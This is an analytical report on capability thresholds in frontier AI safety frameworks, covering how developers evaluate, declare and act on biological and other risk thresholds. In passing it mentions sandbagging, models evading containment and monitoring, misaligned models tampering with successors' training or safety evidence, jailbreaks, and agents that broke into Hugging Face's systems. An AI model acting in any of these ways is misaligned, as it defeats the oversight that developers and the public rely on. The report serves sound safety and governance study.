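# Capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks and how they bind when they carry commercial cost

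## Capability thresholds and the frameworks that contain them

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's policy for managing the most severe risks that its highly capable AI models could create. In it, the developer defines capability thresholds, which are descriptions of things a future model might be able to do, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. The developer also states which safeguards it must have ready before it trains, uses or sells a model with that ability. Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Meta all publish such frameworks.

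Writing a framework costs a company little while the capability it covers is hypothetical. The commercial cost comes when the company has a finished model that customers would pay for, but a rule its own staff wrote years earlier bars the release until the safeguards are ready. OpenAI faced a version of this problem in 2026. *Path to Astra*, a company post of 1 September, placed its new model Astra at the highest level of OpenAI's framework, the first model to be placed there. A company in that position can hold the model back, pay for the safeguards, conclude that the model falls just short of the threshold, or rewrite the rule. The last two options cost much less.

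### The if-then commitment

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, set out the general form of these "if-then commitments": if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. The primer's author had helped develop the idea the year before and was writing to win support for it.

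The worked example is a chatbot that could stand in for an expert adviser on biological and chemical weapons. The tripwire, or "if", is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough that an attempt to make and release a weapon of mass destruction has a substantial chance of success. Once a model can do that, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the coaching out of it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

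The storage rule is meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. The deployment rule addresses "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get around those refusals. Users keep finding them, and when the primer was published, no developer could reliably prevent them without making the model refuse nearly everything.

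Part of the appeal was political, because people who expected dangerous models soon could accept the same commitment as people who doubted that such models would ever arrive. Doubters would expect to pay for little beyond some testing, while those who were worried would expect real safeguards before long. That may help explain how quickly companies signed up. It also means that a doubter's signature is weak evidence of what the company will do if the capability does appear.

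A company can acknowledge that its model has crossed a capability threshold and still release it on schedule if it judges its safeguards good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Microsoft and the four developers above, describes two decisions in sequence. The developer first decides whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if released without extra safeguards. If it does, the developer decides whether the safeguards it has added make it acceptable to deploy the model or train it further. The tripwire in the biology example applies only to the first decision.

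### Why capability, and not computing power or risk

A developer could tie its safeguards to something other than capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the main alternatives.

A compute threshold takes effect when a developer uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Computing power is easy to measure, and using more of it has so far tended to produce more capable models. But as algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computing power. A small model may then be dangerous yet fall below the threshold, while evaluators spend their time on larger models that are harmless. The Forum would use compute only as a first filter.

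A risk threshold limits the harm itself, usually by setting a maximum probability for harm of a given size, such as the yearly chance of an event that kills more than a given number of people. Of the options, this is the closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators do something similar when they cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have a long record of aircraft failures to learn from. AI catastrophes have no comparable record, so estimates of their likelihood rely heavily on expert judgement.

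Developers say capability thresholds became the usual choice because they are more closely tied to harm than computing power is and easier to measure than risk. This explanation seems right but incomplete. Capability thresholds are also convenient because a company that uses them doesn't have to publish the chance of mass death it considers tolerable, as it would with a risk threshold. The Forum touches on this only when it notes that risk thresholds raise hard questions about tradeoffs.

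A model's capabilities alone do not determine how much harm will follow. The same model is far less dangerous when only a few vetted testers can use it than when it is on open sale. Current frameworks deal with this by mixing different types of threshold. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to whether a model would substantially contribute to a scenario that produces one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists "capability or usage" thresholds, one of which applies only to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. One threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) depends on whether the use of a model has already sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate.

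A capability threshold also needs a baseline, because the help a model gives a novice has to be compared with the help available elsewhere. Three developers describe baselines that stay fixed as AI improves. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, according to text reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

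The alternative is to count only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. The Frontier Model Forum says a fixed baseline can put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards, while a marginal one allows "risk creep", in which each release looks harmless compared with the previous one but the total risk keeps rising. Google DeepMind uses both. It judges whether a model has reached a misuse threshold against a fixed baseline, but when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards.

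### Training, internal use and release

Deployment means putting a model to use, whether or not customers are involved. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages: research, where staff train and test it in sealed-off computer environments; internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, where outsiders get access. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

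Where a threshold should apply depends on who could do the harm. Google DeepMind asks for safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, because customers can't misuse a model until they have access to it. It considers the security of the weights during development too, because they can be stolen as soon as they exist. For models that can accelerate AI research, the company extends its deployment safeguards to "high-risk" internal use, though not to further development. Anthropic has a similar concern about misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. It expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

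OpenAI applies its High level to capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and its Critical level to those that could open unprecedented new ones. The High level mainly restricts release, while the Critical level also restricts development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

The commercial cost of a threshold depends on what it restricts. If it restricts only external deployment, the company loses sales but can still use the model for its own research and keep training the next one. If it restricts training, it puts the whole product line at risk.

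### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first on 19 September of that year. Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels", which require stricter protections at each step, are loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. Under it, OpenAI scored models from low to critical in four categories of risk and could deploy only those that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place.

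Google DeepMind's first version, which the company dates to 17 May 2024, was looser. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the other two companies had specified which safeguards went with each level, while Google DeepMind would match them case by case and said it intended to set the pairings later.

Also in May 2024, at an international summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined them afterwards. By December 2025, METR could list twelve published policies, including those of Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company xAI. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. These counts include vague provisions as well as strict ones, so the fact that a company has a safety framework does not reveal much about what it has promised.

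All twelve policies provided for their own revision, and the larger developers have revised theirs freely. Anthropic's July 2026 edition was its ninth. Google DeepMind's fourth, of April 2026, added a lower tier for significant but not severe harm. Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with one under a new title, probably in early 2026, since METR's December survey still listed the old one and Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had evaluated its Muse Spark model, launched on 8 April, under an updated framework. The second edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI still relied on the Preparedness Framework when it classified Astra two weeks later. The table gives OpenAI's second edition and the 2026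 editions of the others.

| Developer and edition | Names of levels | Risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | No graded levels; four named thresholds | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | High; Critical | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
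| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Tracked Capability Level (in some areas); Critical Capability Level | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (2026) | Moderate or lower; high; critical | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control |

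The same threshold name can mean different things at different companies. Google DeepMind's Critical level for weapons covers a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional harm. OpenAI rates a model High if it helps novices with known biological or chemical threats, and reserves Critical for more extreme cases, such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Going by the wording alone, the same model could be Critical at Google DeepMind but only High at OpenAI. Anthropic no longer uses numbered levels to plan for future models, but it still uses "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) for a set of protections already in place.

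### Voluntary promises, and when one binds

These documents began as voluntary promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original 2023 version as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections, and Anthropic (2026) still called the policy voluntary in February 2026. Some laws now attach duties to frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document to address them, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. But each company still writes its own thresholds and, in most cases, judges whether a model has crossed one. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them.

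In this report, a threshold *binds* if it makes the developer act differently to its own commercial disadvantage, whether through delay, use of computing power, lost sales or a product that annoys its users. This test is stricter than compliance, because a company can keep its commitment without changing what it does.

By this definition, a company whose models never come near a threshold complies with it but is not bound by it. The same is true of a company that installs a filter it would have wanted anyway to avoid scandal. A company that loosens a threshold shortly before its model would have crossed it has broken no rule, but the old wording did not bind the company either.

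The definition can also cover less obvious effects, such as extra hiring. Anthropic said of its early policy that several teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of finishing the ASL-3 protections before it had a model that needed them. If the policy was the reason for that hiring, the threshold was binding well before any model reached it, even if the eventual release went out on time. A binding threshold does not necessarily make anyone safer, since a company can spend heavily on a safeguard that does not work.

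It is hard to show that a threshold changed a developer's decision, because nobody observes what the developer would have done without it. In its November 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases", and mentioned pauses in training and its decision to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. These steps had a plain cost and apparently were a change in behaviour. Yet OpenAI attributes them to its safety standards in general, which it had tightened after an incident in July in which its own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A threshold written in April 2025 may have had little influence on them. Crediting the threshold would require evidence that separates its effect from that of the fear of a second incident, such as a decision that OpenAI justified by the threshold at the time, or a comparable developer that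 had no such rule and went ahead.

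## How a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold

Someone has to decide that a model has crossed a threshold before the threshold can cost the company anything. The company's staff design tests based on a description of a harm, then judge from the results whether the model has crossed the threshold. Executives accept or overrule that judgement. Biology is a good area in which to follow this process because the large developers word their biological thresholds in nearly the same way, and because the largest public experiment on whether AI helps novices do dangerous laboratory work was in biology.

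### From a threat to a test

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm, by what route, and where an AI model would help them. Analysts can work back from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, to the help an attacker would need, or they can start with what models already do and ask how people might misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum lists expert surveys, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies among the tools analysts use. At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models. The company's biological tests cover five stages of an attack: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

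The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares how six companies word their thresholds and finds slight variations on one idea. A model crosses the threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. Some companies write "meaningful" or "material" instead of "significant", and none of these words has an agreed meaning. The Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves how much help is too much. This weakens every later step, because no test score can settle whether a model's help is "significant" without a definition of the word.

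Evaluators can't test the threat directly, because that would mean asking novices to build a weapon, so they use proxies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common types. The one that takes the least work is a comparison with an older model. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model already judged safe without safeguards, the evaluators can stop. A "bottleneck" assessment measures one skill that experts believe novices lack and would need to build a weapon, such as working out why an experiment failed. In a threat simulation, people attempt a harmless version of a large part of the attack, some with the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

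OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that signals the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can then order a "deep dive", which might be a laboratory study or a round of red-teaming, in which specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model.

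### Getting the model to do its best

A low score may only mean that the testers prompted the model poorly. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can lower the score just as an inability to answer would. Evaluators therefore try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its most powerful settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that helps a model use tools and carry out long tasks). If the company planned to publish the weights, it would also consider training the model further, as an attacker with a copy could.

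Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because users keep finding better techniques after release. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI suspects sandbagging, it looks for a method that overcomes it or assumes a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

Anthropic's first policy mentioned spending 1% of computing power on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between the model and the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the effort that likely adversaries would make, saying that the science could not yet support a precise buffer. This was probably right scientifically, but it left outsiders with less to check. The published results do not make up for this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports for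 OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and finds all three weak on listing the conditions of elicitation, so readers could see the scores but could not judge how hard the testers had tried.

### Why ruling out is easier than ruling in

Suppose that nobody can make a certain virus without knowing how to rescue a failed experiment. If a novice using the model still can't do this, the novice can't make the virus, so a single test is enough to show that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. If the novice can do it, they may still lack the materials, equipment or manual skill to make the virus. To show that the model has crossed the threshold, evaluators would need evidence that novices can get past every obstacle.

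The usual cut-off for ruling a capability out is the performance of human experts. If novices using the model score well below specialists on the key technical tasks, the Frontier Model Forum considers this evidence that the technical obstacle remains. This argument assumes that the danger begins only near expert level. It can also fail if experts have picked the wrong obstacle, or if an attacker combines two models, one good at ideas and the other at laboratory detail, when neither would be enough alone.

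The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help. According to METR (2026), models overtook human experts in early 2025, when o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

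Evaluators call a test saturated when the top models score nearly full marks and their scores no longer distinguish them. The virology test has not reached that point. But it stopped being useful for classifying models when ordinary frontier models began to pass the expert cut-off, because a test that every new model passes can't show that a model is below the capability threshold.

The developer can then write a harder test, pay for a more realistic one, or add safeguards without waiting for proof. A harder test needs a new cut-off, and expert performance is no longer a natural choice. The evaluators will also have a good idea of where the next model will score when they choose the cut-off. In October 2024, Anthropic moved away from fixed tests altogether because they could miss new risks or prove too strict. It would instead require an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far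 from the threshold. By July 2026, it said it could not specify in much detail which evaluations would decide the matter.

Expert red-teaming has a different weakness, which is that it has no comparison group. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), summarising New York Times reporting, reports that a chatbot told David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, how to alter a known pathogen to resist treatment, and volunteered steps he had not asked about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Relman's alarm is good evidence that the content was dangerous, because he is qualified to recognise it. But it doesn't answer the companies' point, because it doesn't show what a novice would have managed with a search engine.

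### The laboratory trial

Researchers call the extra success that people get from using a model "uplift". The uplift is large on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity and found that those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

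A trial in a physical laboratory gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together represent "reverse genetics", the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous exchanges.

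The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through each one. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

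The trial is strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give a large uplift to people like the participants. It also shows that a high virology score is weak evidence of uplift, since some of those models were already beating specialists on written tests. But the trial does not show that the uplift was zero. So few people in either group finished that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

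The trial also did not match the wording of a threshold. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, whereas Anthropic's threshold at the time assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. That difference would tend to make the trial understate the danger. But participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, as a real attacker would, and this would tend to make the trial overstate it.

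The trial settles much less about current models, because its participants used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 arriving partway through. What the result implies for later models depends on why the novices failed. A better chatbot could help a great deal if the chatbots gave them bad advice, but it might not help much if they lacked tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by practising at the bench.

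There is now fairly good evidence that the models gave participants bad advice. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, one of the two that participants found much harder than expected. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reported on an analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, a research institute. It found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, and that a 2026 model recommended the correct fragments and method. In October, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, had argued that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. One result from the trial fits their view, as 55% of the group without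 AI succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.

Correct advice from a model doesn't show that a novice could use it to complete the work, so evaluators can't conclude from the transcript analysis that a 2026 model has the capability. They also can't rule it out using the 2025 trial, which tested older models. They would need to repeat the trial with current models, which would also be outdated by the time the results were ready. Participants in the 2025 trial finished in August, and the results came out the following February. A company that releases a new model every few months therefore has to classify each one without evidence of this quality.

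Even with a clear result, a developer would still have to estimate how much risk it implies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. A company could find a large effect in the laboratory and still disagree with its critics about how much harm would follow.

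### Three possible findings

Evaluators can conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that they cannot rule it out. They can rule it out if the model convincingly fails at a step necessary to cause the harm, or if they can argue that it is well short of dangerous capability. Concluding that the model has crossed the threshold requires something like a successful threat simulation. If a model passes the written tests but nobody has run the simulation, evaluators cannot support either conclusion, and the developer may classify the model as over the threshold as a precaution.

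OpenAI's framework has no separate category for cases where the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group can find that the model has crossed, find that it has not, or ask for more research. But the company also commits to starting work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross, before any formal decision. In practice, "cannot rule out" became the usual finding in biology. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

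Poor evidence is one reason for this, and cost is probably another. A company can reuse a filter it built for one model on the next, so treating another model as dangerous adds little cost. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards. It is also easier for a company to say that it is treating a model as dangerous than to announce that its product helps amateurs make weapons.

However, "cannot rule out" can mean anything from a remote possibility to near certainty, so the public learns very little about how dangerous the model is. A company that already has the safeguards in place also has less reason to pay for a trial that would narrow the range.

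### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can depart from the scores because OpenAI wants a "holistic judgment" that also considers how reliable the tests were. The group sends its recommendation to OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can do so without consulting the group. It also appoints the group's members and chair, who serve one-year terms. A board committee oversees Leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

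At Anthropic, internal specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and then the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in the meantime. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means, including its thresholds, and so helps decide whether a model has met a threshold that the officer interprets.

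### The incentive not to declare

Everyone who makes these decisions works for the developer or sits on its board, except the members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval Anthropic needs only in those marginal-risk cases. The developer also bears the commercial cost of the decisions. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to separate the people who assess a model from those who build it. That should help with day-to-day pressure, but both teams still answer to the same executives.

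A hypothetical example shows how the incentive works. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, and H the expected harm if it has crossed and the company adds none. Assume for simplicity that the safeguards prevent all of the harm. They are worth having for society when p × H is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/H. If C is $50 million and H is $1 billion, the company should declare a crossing once p passes 5%.

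Now suppose that the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, while strangers bore the rest. It still pays all of C, so if it considers only its own finances, it compares $50 million with p × $100 million and has a financial reason to declare only when p passes 50%. If its evaluators put p at 20%, the expected harm to everyone is $200 million, four times the cost of preventing it, but the company's own share is $20 million, less than the $50 million the safeguards cost. If its share of the harm were below 5%, it would not pay for them even if it were certain that the model had crossed the threshold.

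The gap is likely to be widest for the worst harms. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so it bears a smaller share of the harm as the harm grows.

The example ignores that executives may care about deaths that would never appear in their accounts, and that a company may gain customers from a reputation for caution. C also falls once the safeguards exist. If protecting the next model costs only $5 million, the company in the example is willing to declare at 5%. This may partly explain why precautionary findings became common in biology, and it suggests that the incentive is strongest the first time a company faces a given kind of threshold.

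The example also takes p as given, but in practice the company produces that number too. The evaluators can keep p low without lying, by stopping elicitation a little early, putting off an expensive trial, or interpreting "significantly" in the company's favor, and each of these choices is easy to defend.

Precautionary classification is the most direct remedy, because it lets a company act on a small probability that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's affirmative case went further by shifting the burden of proof, so that a lack of evidence counted against release. Someone inside the company still has to judge whether the case is good enough.

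Outside testers can check that judgement. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) expects them to confirm safety claims and bring independent methods and extra expertise. OpenAI uses them when it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and they are "available and feasible". Anthropic is stricter about whom it accepts. Its reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone who works there, and they may publish their disagreements. But Anthropic only has to commission such a review if its trust asks for one, or if a report on a model that has crossed the AI R&D threshold is heavily redacted. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so a lenient classification can remove the duty to have outsiders check it.

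Outsiders don't have the final say either. Relman told the New York Times that the company whose chatbot alarmed him added safeguards after his tests, but that he found them insufficient. Independent evidence can also have industry ties. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, helped pay for the laboratory trial, though the funders had no authority over its design.

Employees who disagree have formal ways to object. OpenAI's staff can request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations of the framework. Anthropic gives the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and accepts anonymous complaints. At least one recipient of these complaints is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer go to a board member. Anthropic also promises not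 to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These channels are more useful to an employee who has seen someone skip a required test than to one who thinks the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 20% when the official estimate is 2%, because an executive who weighs the evidence and reaches the convenient answer has not broken the policy.

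## What crossing a threshold requires, and its first uses in 2025 and early 2026

When executives decide that a model has crossed a threshold, their company's framework requires them to apply safeguards to it. All four large developers firmly commit to having safeguards in place before releasing such a model to the public. They are much vaguer about how good the safeguards must be, and each leaves that judgement to people inside the company.

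### OpenAI's rule for High

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must also have security controls while developing the model, mainly to stop anyone from stealing the weights.

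The other requirements depend on the risk area. In biology, OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model on a large scale inside the company, because a model skilled at hacking might get around the software that OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it. OpenAI would then struggle to control every other risk. For AI self-improvement, the framework's table of thresholds lists only security controls. A model as useful to every OpenAI researcher as a strong mid-career engineer would be High in that area, but this entry would put no new condition on its sale.

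OpenAI gives no number for "sufficiently minimize" and sets the standard for its own deployments case by case. Staff list how a particular deployment could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards for each possibility. They also decide how to measure each safeguard and what result would be good enough. They record all of this in a Safeguards Report, with an estimate of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes, which it tries to keep "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

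OpenAI can make three kinds of argument about misuse: that users won't get dangerous help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks, that its monitoring will catch misusers before they do too much harm, or that everyone with access is trustworthy. An appendix gives examples of safeguards that would support each argument, including filtered training data, account bans and identity checks, but OpenAI describes these as illustrations, not a checklist. The argument from trust affects sales most directly, because a company that relies on it has to check who its customers are and turn some away.

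### What the 2023 rule required

Under OpenAI's first framework, staff would test a model before and after adding safeguards and give it a risk level each time. OpenAI could deploy the model only if its risk level after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that level was high or below.

For example, a model that could help anyone who had taken an introductory biology course create a biological threat would score high before safeguards. OpenAI would then have evaluators try as hard as they could to get the same help from the safeguarded version. If they got only help useful to existing experts, the model would score medium and OpenAI could sell it.

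Outsiders could at least see the pass mark under this rule, since OpenAI had described the levels in advance. In 2025 the company stopped repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model, which it called a "flawed approach". The criticism had merit, because a model that refuses will do badly on a capability test even if a jailbreak would easily undo the refusal, and such a test can't measure how well the company monitors its users. But the new rule is harder to check from outside, because it replaces a score on a published scale with a judgement about each safeguard.

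### The halt rule for Critical

For models with Critical capability, the April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The requirement appears in all three risk areas with only a trivial difference in wording.

Read literally, "specified" means that the halt ends once OpenAI has set out what the safeguards must be, even if it hasn't built them. A separate rule closes much of this gap by requiring a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development. To continue, OpenAI therefore needs a written standard and safeguards that it judges adequate. Its Leadership makes the final decision on both.

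The text does not define "further development." It could mean only additional training of the model in question, or it could also include building a successor with the model's help. The 2023 edition was clearer that a halt would not prevent work that made the model safer.

The older rule also applied earlier in a model's development, because a forecast could trigger it. In one of its worked examples, staff find a better prompting technique and predict that a model will reach critical in cybersecurity within six months, once its training is finished. OpenAI then stops training until it has safeguards that would keep the score at high or below. Under the 2025 edition, a model that OpenAI expects to reach Critical needs additional safeguards during development, but the instruction to halt appears next to the description of a model that already has the capability.

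The halt rule seems to have been a stopgap, since OpenAI had no Critical models when it wrote the rule and expected to revise the framework before it had one. The appendix describes safeguards only for High. OpenAI was still relying on this edition when it classified Astra as Critical in September 2026.

### Anthropic's two ASL-3 standards

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 included a deployment standard to guard against misuse and a security standard to guard against theft of the model's weights.

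To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic had to show through red-teaming that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that made them much more able to cause a catastrophe than other available tools would. It also had to have several layers of defence, be able to find and fix jailbreaks quickly, and decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was working. It could give trusted users a version with fewer safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and record-keeping, provided the same assurance.

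The word "consistent" matters because a single dangerous answer may be of little use to a novice who needs help with dozens of steps. Suppose a model's training makes it refuse 90% of dangerous requests, and a filter catches 90% of those that get past the training. If the two fail independently, only 1% of dangerous requests succeed. But someone who tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance, will get at least one answer about 63% of the time. A jailbreak that defeats both layers is a greater danger, because the attacker can then get an answer to nearly every question until the company notices.

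Anthropic did not say how many hours of red-teaming were enough or what success rate would count as failure. It said the right bar depended on other factors, such as how quickly it could respond to a jailbreak. That is reasonable, but it means two honest executives could look at the same results and disagree about whether the model had met the standard.

The security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who were not specifically targeting the company. It did not cover states that did target the company, and a change in the same edition also excluded sophisticated insiders. Anthropic expected that 5–10% of its employees would need to work on security or closely related tasks, one of the few figures in the standard.

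Anthropic was more explicit than OpenAI about what would happen if the safeguards weren't ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were quicker to put in place. These might include blocking some answers or passing questions on a dangerous subject to a less capable model. Among measures that were safe enough, Anthropic would choose those that changed the customer's experience least. If no interim measure was adequate, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It expected to need these steps only rarely.

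If a model needed the ASL-3 security standard and Anthropic had not met it, the rules also required the company to pause training any other model that was at least as capable. This requirement depended only on security, so an unfinished misuse filter would not have stopped training.

Anthropic's obligations, like OpenAI's, became less definite at the higher levels. Anthropic expected a model that could substantially help a state weapons programme to need "ASL-4" protections, but it had not yet defined them. It promised to do so before training or deploying such a model.

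### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's response centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company made safety cases part of its procedure for misuse in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). In September, it extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities (Google DeepMind, 2025).

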